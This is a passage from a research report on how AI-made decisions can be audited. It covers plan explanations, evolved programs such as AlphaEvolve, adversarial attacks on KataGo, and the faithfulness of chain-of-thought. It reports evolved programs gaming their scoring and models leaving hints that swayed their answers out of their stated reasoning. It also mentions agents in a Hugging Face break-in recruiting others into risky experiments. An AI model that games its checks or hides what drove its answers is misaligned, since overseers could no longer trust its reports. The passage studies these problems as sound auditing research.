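Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) write in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* that a plan conveys how to reach a goal "but not the reasons for the choices it embodies". They showed plans to 15 people and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, nearly all of them contrastive, asking why the plan did one thing and not another. The most common type asked why the plan included a certain action at all.

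Their method answers such a question by turning it into a constraint, adding the constraint to the problem and running the planner again to produce an alternative plan. In *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019), the user then sees which actions stayed the same, which ones the new plan added or removed, and the difference in cost. A validator also checks the new plan against the original problem. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) extends the approach to problems that combine separate actions with continuous change, which is a different sense of "hybrid" from the one used in this report.

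Suppose a user asks why the hand puts C on the table and not on B. The planner returns the other four-step plan, which replaces one action and has the same cost. The user learns that nothing in the formal problem favours either plan. If the user asks why the hand doesn't lift A first, the planner finds that no plan can begin that way, which fully explains why C has to move first.

The delivery van from the start of this report is a harder case. If someone asks why it visits the clinic before the school, the method answers that the other order takes 90 minutes instead of 80. That is the system's reason if the plan came from the network that favours short routes. But the method would give the same answer if the plan came from the network that favours the north of the town, which ignores driving time. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations can't directly answer questions about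 the planning process, because the method treats the planner as interchangeable. They point to other tools for those questions, such as one that displays a planner's search tree.

Contrastive questions can still expose a bad choice. On the day when the shorter route starts in the south, the north-first network picks the longer one. Asking why the van doesn't start in the south would produce a valid plan that is ten minutes shorter, and the company would have to justify the detour. Several results like this would be evidence of a preference for the north, even though it appears in no single explanation.

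### Proving that no cheaper plan exists

A certificate of optimality rules out every lower-cost plan at once, whereas a contrastive question tests one alternative at a time. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, explain that a planner that looks for the lowest-cost plan guarantees three things: that its plan works, that no lower-cost plan exists, and that any problem it reports as unsolvable really is. The plan itself is the certificate for the first guarantee, but the other two need separate proofs. Researchers introduced general certificates of unsolvability for planning in 2017, and work on certificates of optimality is more recent.

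The proof uses a rule about states and costs that holds at the start and stays true after every possible action. For the three blocks, the rule gives the fewest actions needed to reach each state.

| Situation | Actions needed so far |
|---|---|
| C is on A | At least 0 |
| The hand holds C | At least 1 |
| C is off A, and the hand is empty or holds B | At least 2 |
| The hand holds A | At least 3 |
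| A is on C | At least 4 |

The third row covers only states in which A is not on C. The blocks start in the first row, and no action can move them down by more than one row. For example, the hand can't lift A while C is on it, and it has to let go of C before it can lift A. Reaching the last row therefore takes at least four actions, so both four-step plans are as short as possible. A reader can confirm this by checking the possible actions, without knowing how the planner searched.

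Dold and colleagues express such arguments as inequalities that an existing proof checker can verify. They also show how A*, a standard search algorithm, can produce the certificates with modest extra work.

A certificate of optimality can justify a plan, but it only partly explains why the system chose it. If a system is designed to return an optimal plan and only one exists, the certificate explains why that plan was the right output. It doesn't explain the choice between the two shortest plans for the blocks, or distinguish between the two delivery networks, which return the same 80-minute route. When a certificate shows that a task is unsolvable, "there is no plan" is the only correct answer, so there is no choice to explain. Such a certificate would be useful for systems like the ones that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested, which rarely identified impossible tasks.

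### The Perseverance drives of December 2025

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres across Mars on routes that Claude had planned. These were the first AI-planned drives on another world, according to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which manages the rover. Signals take too long to reach Mars for anyone to steer the rover live, so its drivers normally study the terrain and send it a series of waypoints.

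Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how Claude took over this job. JPL's engineers gave it data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude analysed orbital images and slope data, and identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. It joined ten-metre segments into a path, then criticised and revised its own work. The result was a set of driving commands in Rover Markup Language.

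The engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. JPL says this was to make sure the commands were compatible with the flight software, and Anthropic adds that the simulation predicted the rover's positions and any hazards on the way. The engineers also reviewed the route and made small changes. One stretch ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Ground-level pictures, which Claude hadn't seen, showed the ripples more clearly, so the drivers split that stretch into shorter segments. Sand can trap a rover permanently, as it did Spirit, an earlier rover, in 2009.

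This arrangement closely resembles LLM-Modulo. The language model proposed a route, and both the simulation and the engineers' review could reveal problems with it. The ripples show why it helps for reviewers to have information the proposer lacked.

Neither account mentions a record of why Claude chose this route over others. If the engineers saved the terrain features it identified, with their positions, that list would show which hazards Claude had identified, but not how it weighed them against one another or against a longer drive. JPL says that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners, but Anthropic says that it had not seen the ground-level pictures. An auditor would want to settle this discrepancy first, because a path between two patches of ripples could mean either that Claude assessed the gap as wide enough or that its images didn't show how narrow the gap was.

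The checks were probably enough for these two drives, because the engineers mainly needed to know that the rover would arrive safely. They could also have asked a contrastive question by having Claude plan a route that avoided the corridor and comparing the two routes in the simulation. Claude's reasons will matter more if people review its routes less closely. The engineers estimate that using Claude will halve the time needed to plan a route, and if some of that time is saved on review, more will depend on Claude's judgement of the terrain.

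### Go and the moves that no validator can judge

A validator can check whether a plan works because the goal is in the problem file. In the board game Go, a rule check can confirm only that a move is legal. Proving that a move is good is usually impractical, so a Go program has to rely on a learned evaluation.

KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, and combines these in a tree search of the same general type as AlphaProof's. A player can read the lines of play it searches and the estimate for each, and many professionals use it to analyse their games. Every move therefore seems to have a clear reason, which is that it led to the best estimate.

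Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo. Their best one won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings that made KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo's search made ten million visits to positions for each move. Amateurs could beat this program, but it beat KataGo by steering the game into a type of position that KataGo misjudged. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and was often corrected only a move before the decisive loss.

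A log of KataGo's search would have been a faithful record of why the program chose these losing moves. A reader could have seen that the moves had high estimates, but not that the estimates were wrong or why. People had used KataGo since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Readable game records did help once the weakness was known. An expert on the team studied them, learned the opponent's strategy and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help.

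The researchers also looked inside the network, comparing its activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, only one of which had the feature that KataGo misjudged. A few channels in one layer responded very differently. Later training against the weakness changed the same channels. These findings are a first step towards understanding the bad estimates, which the search log can't explain.

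Repairing the weakness has been difficult. In December 2022 KataGo's developers began to include positions of this type in its training. The original opponent soon lost nearly every game, but after further training it won 47% of its games against an updated version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): the developers' training on example positions, repeated rounds in which an attacker and a defender trained against each other, and a different type of neural network. Each failed against newly trained opponents. One won 81% of its games against the program trained in repeated rounds, though its own training used less than 5% as much computing power. Another won 56% against KataGo's May 2024 network, even when KataGo searched very deeply.

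Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original one, and people can easily learn to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo is vulnerable because it learns mainly from games against itself, and an opponent with the same blind spot is unlikely to expose it.

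## Programs written by AI that then make the decisions

If a short program had produced KataGo's estimates, a reader could have worked out where each one came from. Such a program is a decision rule, and is the strongest case for auditability because the computer runs the same text that a person reads.

### A scheduling rule in a few lines

Google's data centres use a system called Borg to assign computing jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of memory can't take more jobs even if its processors are idle, so poor assignments waste capacity. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, print a rule that an AI system wrote for this problem. Let p be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

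−(p + m + m/p + p/m)

and the highest score wins. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory.

| Machine | Free cores | Free memory | p | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.00 |
| B | 10 | 20 GB | 0.2 | 0.4 | −3.10 |
| A, if another job takes 6 GB first | 4 | 10 GB | 0.5 | 0.8 | −3.53 |

Machine A gets the job unless another job has taken 6 GB of A's memory, in which case B gets it. A reader can also predict some decisions without doing the sums. The sum of the two ratios is smallest when p equals m, so the rule favours machines on which the job would use up both resources evenly. Among those machines, it picks the one with the most free capacity. It would therefore choose a third machine with 8 cores and 32 GB free over A.

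The two delivery networks from the start of this report produced identical documents. If the networks were written as code, an auditor would see at once that one subtracts points for driving time and the other adds points for a first stop in the north.

Readers still have to check what the symbols mean. The code calls p "cpu_residual", although a residual is normally what is left over. Anyone who relied on the name would conclude that the rule favours nearly full machines, when it does the opposite. Borg also weighs other objectives, so the rule doesn't always determine the choice by itself. The rule ranks only machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a bad score can waste capacity but can't put a job on a machine that is too small.

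### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve find programs

The method behind this rule goes back to FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) describe in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. A person supplies a scoring program, a simple first solution and usually a fixed skeleton around the part to improve. FunSearch shows a language model two earlier programs and has it write a new version. FunSearch then runs the new version through the scoring program, discards it if it fails, and otherwise stores it with its score.

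FunSearch chooses partly at random which earlier programs to show the model. It groups programs with identical results, and the probability of picking a group with score s is proportional to e^(s/T), where T is a temperature setting. When T is 1, a group is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one that scores a point lower. Within the group, shorter programs are more likely to be picked. FunSearch evolves several populations separately. Every four hours it deletes the worse half of the populations and restarts each from a good program in a surviving population. The published results took about a million samples from the model.

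Readable code led to a discovery in one case. FunSearch wrote a program that builds a set of 12-coordinate vectors, which raised a long-studied lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers noticed that the program treated the coordinates as four matching groups of three, a pattern they would have been much less likely to see in a bare list of vectors. They then searched only for sets with this kind of symmetry and raised the bound to 2.2202.

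AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines, whereas FunSearch wrote single functions of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve also uses stronger models and needs only thousands of samples. To improve Borg's existing scheduling rule, it tested candidates in a simulator built from past workloads. Novikov and colleagues then tested the best candidate on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, and Google deployed it everywhere. The new rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, and had been in use for more than a year when Google DeepMind (2025) announced it. The team preferred it to a policy learned by a neural network because it performed better and because code is easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy.

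AlphaEvolve has since become a regular tool at Google. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that in two days the system found better rules for what to keep in a computer's cache, a job that had previously taken people months. Changes to the rules the Spanner database uses to reorganise its files reduced the extra data it writes by 20%.

### Bin-packing rules that experts struggled to explain

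Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that FunSearch's programs "tend to be interpretable", meaning easier to understand than a list of numbers. In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) tested a stronger version of this claim on programs that pack items into as few bins as possible, placing each item as it arrives. Under the usual rule, best fit, each item goes into the bin where it would leave the least space.

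One FunSearch program is for bins of capacity 150 and items of size 20 to 100. It scores each bin by the space the item would leave:

| Space left | Score |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 to 21 | 0.9 to 0.98 |
| More than 21 | 0.99 |

An empty bin always has at least 50 left after any item, so some bin always scores 0.99. The program therefore never picks a bin that would have 8 to 21 left, and ten lines of its code are useless. It uses a bin if the fit is very tight and otherwise picks one with plenty of room. This makes sense because no item is smaller than 20, so a bin with less than 20 left can never take another, and it is better to close bins only when they are almost full. On runs of 500 items, the program used about 2% fewer bins than best fit.

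Another program, for a different mix of sizes, could not be understood by this kind of reading. It computes a formula with squares and cubes for each bin, reverses the sign unless the fit is exact, and then subtracts the score of the neighbouring bin. Herrmann and Pallez, who specialise in scheduling, could not explain the last step from the code. They ran the program on 50,000 items and compared each decision with that of a simpler rule. The program behaved much like the first one, with a threshold of about 20 that appears nowhere in the code. They concluded that they had studied it as they would a black box.

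That is slightly too harsh, because anyone can compute any single decision of this program by hand. They can also see from the last line that the order of the bins matters, which someone testing a black box might not think to check. But the researchers are right that calculating a decision is different from understanding the rule. They also wrote a simpler rule with two adjustable thresholds, which outperformed the two programs by an average of 0.71% and 0.12% after a few minutes of tuning on a laptop. They admit that knowing a better rule than best fit existed may have helped them find theirs.

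### Planning heuristics written in Python

A classical planner decides which states to explore first by using a heuristic, a function that estimates how far each state is from the goal. In AlphaProof, a neural network guides the search instead. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had language models write the heuristic as Python code, which makes the search policy itself readable.

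The researchers prompted each model 25 times for each of eight types of planning problem. They ran every candidate heuristic on up to 99 training tasks and kept the one that solved the most, using speed to break ties. The chosen heuristics then guided a simple search on 720 new and generally larger tasks. A bad heuristic can slow this search but can't make it return an invalid plan.

| Heuristic | Planner | Tasks solved of 720 |
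|---|---|---|
| Written by DeepSeek R1 | Python | 373 |
| FF, a standard general heuristic | Python | 243 |
| Best of six general heuristics | C++ | 324 |
| Best existing learned heuristic | C++ | 371 |

The result is impressive because the Python planner is much slower than the C++ one. On one type of problem, however, DeepSeek R1's heuristics solved only 4 of 90 tasks, while FF solved 10 in the same planner. All the experiments together cost about $7.

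The heuristic for stacking blocks looks at each block that the goal mentions. If the block is not on the right thing, the heuristic adds 2, plus 2 for every block above it. A misplaced block in the robot's hand adds 1. Take the three blocks from the previous section, with C on A and the goal of putting A on C. At the start, A is misplaced with one block above it, so the estimate is 4. Once the hand has lifted C, the planner compares the next moves:

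| Next move | Estimated distance to the goal |
|---|---|
| Put C on the table | 2 |
| Put C on B | 2 |
| Put C back on A | 4 |

The heuristic explains why the planner doesn't put C back. It also shows that the table and B score equally, so the planner uses its tie-breaking rule to choose between them.

The code is also more reliable than descriptions of it. Corrêa and colleagues describe the heuristic as adding 1 for the misplaced block itself, but their printed code adds 2, so someone who relied on the description would wrongly compute 3 for the starting position.

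Reading the code can reveal faults that tests miss. In another problem type, a worker collects spanners and tightens nuts, and DeepSeek R1's heuristic finds the worker by searching for "bob", the name used in the example tasks. If the worker had a different name, the heuristic would return infinity for every state, which marks them all as hopeless. The heuristic solved 70 of its 90 test tasks, so the problem was not visible from the score, but the assumption is written in a comment in the code.

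### Replacing a network with a tree or a program

An organisation may already have a neural policy that works well but want to replace it with a readable one. VIPER, from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), trains a decision tree to imitate the neural policy. The tree checks a series of conditions, such as whether a speed is above some limit, and each path ends in an action.

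*MAVIPER* (2022) explains VIPER's training loop. VIPER runs the latest tree, records the states it reaches, and labels each with the action the network would take. It adds these to its examples and trains a new tree, and after many rounds it returns the best one. It weights each state by the gap between the network's estimates for the best and worst actions, so that states where a mistake would do more harm count for more. A state with estimates of 10 and 2 gets a weight of 8, so it appears 80 times as often in training as a state with estimates of 10 and 9.9, which gets a weight of 0.1.

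According to a lemma in the VIPER paper, the tree's total shortfall compared with the network over T steps equals T times its average loss per step, measured on the states the tree reaches. An average loss of 0.01 over 200 steps therefore produces a shortfall of 2 points. The lemma doesn't limit the shortfall, and the paper acknowledges that the usual theoretical guarantee for this kind of imitation doesn't apply to decision trees. A small shortfall also doesn't mean that the tree and the network take the same action in any particular state.

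An engineer can only guarantee how the tree behaves. The tree has a finite number of paths, so someone can trace every decision and may be able to prove, for example, that a controller never accelerates above a certain speed. That proof applies to the system if the tree is in control. If the company keeps the network in control and shows auditors the tree, the tree only approximates the network, like the race-based rule in Rudin's example, and the network may still accelerate in a state where the tree would brake.

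*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) searches for a program instead of a tree. A person first limits the form the program can take. The search then makes small changes to a candidate program and keeps those that bring its actions closer to a trained network's. A half-finished program might steer a simulated car into a wall, a situation the network never gets into, so the method also records what the network would do in the situations the program creates. According to the survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the programs perform worse than the networks but still satisfactorily. The driving programs also steered more smoothly than the network they imitated.

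### Long programs and programs that contain networks

Trees and programs become harder for people to follow as they grow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a computer can always trace a decision through one of VIPER's trees, but a person can't work through a deep one. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees are not the best available trade-off between size and performance, so some of that size is avoidable.

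Sometimes the extra size is useful. *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics* (2020) compares two programs that detect when an animal in a video is sniffing. The one with two levels of nested operations is simple but inaccurate, while the one with eight levels is about as good as a neural network but harder to interpret. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) limits its scheduling programs to four levels for this reason.

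AlphaEvolve's users often don't read the programs it writes. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 experiments over three months. A run can produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long, and the mathematicians judged progress mainly from score charts, pictures and the mathematical objects the programs produced. That is reasonable in mathematics, where they want the object itself and can check it separately, but it would be a poor way to audit a program that decides who gets a loan.

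A readable program can also leave the decision to a neural network. In one example in the AlphaEvolve paper, AlphaEvolve evolves code that defines an image classifier. The code sets the number and type of layers, but the classifier's answers depend on weights it learns later. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve has also improved a network that proposes settings for electricity grids, raising the share of workable proposals from 14% to over 88%. An engineer could read every line AlphaEvolve wrote for such a system and still not know why the network proposed a certain setting. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) point out in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* that a neural network is itself a kind of program, so writing a policy as a program doesn't guarantee that anyone can interpret it.

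### Scores that reward the wrong thing

The search keeps whatever scores well, including programs that exploit a mistake in the scoring. A mathematician in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. In *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a program meant to spread work evenly across the parts of a large AI model did so by giving 97% of them zero weight.

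Short code can make such faults easy to find. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules that decide which parts of a text a language model keeps in its limited working memory. One winning program ranked the parts correctly but omitted the step that cuts the list to the allowed length, so it kept everything. The scoring program never checked the length. A programmer can see from the last line of the code that this step is missing.

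Other exploits are much harder to spot. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) found that three of five scoring programs accepted solutions that skipped most of the task. In the worst run on one task, the 69 top-scoring programs all used the same exploit. On another task, programs had to plan data transfers across a network, and the scorer calculated the price from figures that each program supplied. Running a program again gave the same false price, so the researchers could catch the fault only by comparing the submitted network with the real one.

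*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) uses a second AI agent to read each successful program and exclude those that exploit the scoring. The second agent could not do this if the candidates were unreadable neural networks, but it can still make mistakes when reading programs.

### Can people predict what these programs do?

There is little direct evidence on whether people can interpret programmatic policies. Bashir and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had tested this systematically, and that researchers usually printed an example and declared it readable. They proposed a cheaper test that uses language models instead of people. One model explains a program in plain English without going line by line, a second tries to rebuild the program from the explanation, and the score measures how similarly the two programs behave. Scores fell when they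 added useless lines to programs for playing a strategy game. Their milder version added ten such lines to each computer-written program, about as many as FunSearch's first bin-packing program contains. But the test measures what GPT-4 can follow, and they say that studies with people should remain the standard.

*Summarization Programs* (2022) tested people on programs that list the steps by which a model builds a summary. Participants predicted the programs for 31 documents before and after studying ten examples, and the main measure of overlap with the real programs rose from 74.4 to 78.0. The improvement is modest, and the three participants were authors of the paper. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) used automatic measures of how easily a person could work through a policy. It found that no one type of policy gives the best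 balance of readability and performance on every task, so a general claim that trees or programs are interpretable is weak evidence that a particular one is.

### Why the model wrote this program

The code doesn't show why the language model wrote it. Results can also vary widely between attempts, and only 4 of FunSearch's 140 attempts at one problem found the record-breaking solution. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that displays the population of programs with their scores and strategies and lets users compare them. With a complete history, an auditor could trace a program's ancestry and see which change raised the score, but not why the model proposed it.

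A program may often have little ancestry to trace. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) found that two simple methods matched or beat elaborate evolutionary systems in every area tested. In the comparison by tokens mentioned above, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 cases. When a program is the best of many separate attempts, as in the planning experiment, its score explains why the system kept it, and the only unknown is why the model wrote it.

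For a short decision rule, those reasons usually don't matter much. If a delivery program adds points for a first stop in the north, the company can judge that line and delete it without knowing why the model wrote it. An auditor has more reason to ask about the origin of a program with several thousand lines that nobody has read in full, because a harmful line could go unnoticed.

The purpose of a line also matters when conditions change. The bin-packing program's threshold of 21 works because no item is smaller than 20, but nothing in the code records this. If the company starts to ship smaller items, a bin with 15 left is no longer useless, but the program will still avoid it. An engineer can see the 21 in the code but has to work out separately why it is there.

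## Chain-of-thought in pure language models

The code of a decision rule doesn't show why a language model wrote it, but the model may have written pages of reasoning first. An auditor of a pure language model, which works without a checker or solver, has little to read besides this chain-of-thought. It looks more like an explanation than a Lean proof does, because it is in ordinary language and often contains options, doubts and changes of direction.

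Many researchers treat chain-of-thought as a way to interpret the model. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain-of-thought did so. Among papers on autonomous systems, the figure was 17 out of 27. Investigators rely on it too. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) cites the work of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR analysed the raw reasoning text of the OpenAI agents involved in the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and reported that some agents had recruited others into risky experiments.

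### One network writes both the reasons and the answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each one from the question and everything it has written so far. The answer comes last, so the reasoning text is part of the input that produces it. But the question is also part of that input, and most of the computation behind each token never appears in the text. The model could therefore get the answer directly from the question and write reasons that don't affect the answer.

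A pure language model can give an answer that doesn't follow from its chain of thought, because it has nothing like the solvers described earlier, which force the answer to follow from what the model wrote.

Training can strengthen the connection between a model's written steps and its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes ordinary models that are asked to explain their steps from reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering and reward mainly for the final result. An ordinary model's explanation is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. The training of reasoning models favours text that helps the model reach a right answer. But Puduppully and colleagues point out that a reward for right answers doesn't require the text to be a valid argument for them.

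### Planting a hint

To test whether a model's stated reasons are complete, researchers can ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who found that suggestions from a supposed expert changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

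Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each text presented the hint as a basis for the answer. The share that did ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no clear link to model size. Young also scored the texts with a second method, which passed any that contained a telltale phrase and sent the rest to a panel of three other language models.

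| What the hint claimed | Texts that passed, Claude Sonnet 4 | Texts that passed, phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading software expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

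The scores in the professor's row depend heavily on the scoring method. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) reports 883 texts with this hint that passed the second method and failed Claude's judgement, and only two that did the reverse. A text might mention the professor but argue for the answer on other grounds. It would then pass a search for "the professor said" but fail with a judge who asks whether the argument depends on the professor. The method also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 under the second method and seventh under Claude's.

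For the same reason, Young's 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 doesn't show that the model had improved since Chen's 39%. Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was looser, and the model may have changed. An auditor can't make much use of either number without knowing the hints and scoring method behind it.

An audit also depends on which text the auditor gets. Reasoning models write their working separately from the reply that users see. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words connected with the hint. In 55.4% of cases such words appeared only in the working, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 replies contained any. The search was crude, since it counted words as common as "source" and "evaluation", but the gap between the working and the replies is too large for this to explain entirely.

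Stated reasons can also misrepresent how a model reached its answer when there is no planted hint. Arcuschin et al. (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both questions and gave a coherent argument for each answer.

### Leaving something out

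In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A chain of thought can omit an influence and still be accurate about the rest, and any short account of what a large network computed has to leave most of it out.

They first reproduced the problem on three small models, where at least 80% of the texts failed to mention the hint that had changed the answer. They then replaced each of these texts with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had mattered. This happened for 60% of the texts in one setting, but for a far smaller share in many others. They also found that a hint could influence the answer partly through the text without being mentioned in it. A forum post, *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, suggests that a hint can do this by swaying many small choices along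 the way, each of which reads plausibly.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write many texts for the same question. If c of n texts mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k texts drawn from them does so is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If two of ten texts mention the hint, the chance is 20% for one draw and 67% for four. With the professor hint, one model went from a much lower starting point to nearly 90% at 16 draws. With hints hidden in metadata or formatting, extra draws made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the single text was merely incomplete.

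They are right that omitting a hint doesn't make the whole text false. But an auditor usually has to judge one decision from the one text that came with it, and the fifteen other texts the model might have written don't help. An auditor who suspects bias is also looking for the kind of influence that these texts leave out. If an applicant's postcode sways a dozen small judgements in a loan decision, the text may describe well how those judgements led to a refusal without mentioning that the postcode influenced them.

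### Finding the point where the answer settles

Other tests measure how much the chain of thought affects the model's answer, rather than what the text mentions. Tamera Lanham and colleagues introduced several in 2023, in which they cut the text short or added mistakes to it. According to Young, they found that the answer depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off reasoning texts after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. They used only texts that had made the model much more confident of its answer. The model's confidence typically jumped at a single sentence, often around the middle of the text, rather than rising gradually. The jump came 13% to 23% of the way through the text for one Gemma model and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b.

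They then corrupted some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to hard mathematics problems, changing each by up to five. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when a fifth of the numbers before the jump were altered, and in 95% when a fifth of those after it were. The later part often contained language about doubting and rechecking, which had almost no effect on the result. The rechecking may still be genuine, since a check that finds no mistake also leaves the answer unchanged, but a reader can't take "let me verify this" as evidence that the answer was still open.

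In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its internal activity, and ran them at every point in the chain of thought. For comparison, a second language model read the text so far and reported any answer it indicated. On MMLU, a set of questions that mostly test recall, the probes could predict DeepSeek-R1's answer almost from the start, long before the second model could. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes began near chance and improved at about the same rate as the second model.

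Boppana and colleagues measured this by comparing how fast the two kinds of prediction improve over the course of the text. A difference near zero means the text reveals the answer about as fast as the network arrives at it. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS-120B, the two benchmarks differed less, at 0.435 and 0.227. Changes of direction in the text also seem meaningful, because they appeared almost only in responses where the probes' predictions shifted a lot, though the two did not reliably occur at the same moment.

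Access to the network's internal activity also helps detect unfaithful text. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, trained a detector on such activity and tested it on five datasets with known labels. With Qwen3, the detector's average accuracy was 0.749, compared with 0.5 for guessing and about 0.575 for a language model that judged from the text alone. An auditor relying on the detector would still misjudge roughly one text in four.

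Checking whether the answer is correct cannot replace these tests. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) compared the earlier steps that each step logically needs with the steps that the model's output depends on. The size of the mismatch was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right.

### Reasoning that the model has to write down

The model can use the professor hint without writing anything, just as it can answer an easy recall question. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) examines clues that take some work to use. One of its 131 clues was an email exchange about a brainteaser. A donkey bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and leaves 8, so the piece was 11 inches long. According to one email, the target answer is that number plus 4.

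METR paired the clues with mathematics problems the models could not solve, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue. It also measured how often each model could decipher a clue without writing any reasoning. For clues the models could almost never decipher that way, METR examined 21,272 runs and found only three in which the written reasoning plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

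That standard is deliberately generous. METR illustrates it with a clue that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". If the model claims to have seen the multiplication in a dream, then works out 16 and adds 7, its text would pass because it shows the steps, even though the stated source is false. Under a stricter standard, which requires the model to admit using the clue, the models often failed even on hard clues. So the result supports trusting the text about what the model worked out much more than about where it got its starting point.

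METR also had a language model guess from the text alone whether a solution had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the solutions that had and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that had not. The results held up under modest attempts to prompt the models into hiding their reasoning. When clue use is rare, however, even a small false-positive rate can make most flags wrong. If one solution in 100 used a clue, then among 10,000 solutions the detector would flag about 99 that did and 376 that did not, so only about one flag in five would be right. A reviewer who read only the flagged solutions would still read about 475 instead of 10,000.

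These findings fit those of Boppana and colleagues. The text is most informative when the model needs it to get the answer, but what a model needs to write down varies between models. The probes predicted MMLU answers earlier in larger DeepSeek models than in smaller ones. METR's models date from 2025, and stronger ones can probably decipher some of the same clues without writing out their reasoning. An auditor therefore can't assume that a task that required written reasoning from an older model will require it from a newer one.

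### Models trained on a planner's search

Ordinary prose has no exact rules, so it is hard to check whether a reasoning step written in it is valid. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Beyond Semantics* by training language models to write the execution records of a planning algorithm. Like chain-of-thought, these records come before the answer, but a program can check every line.

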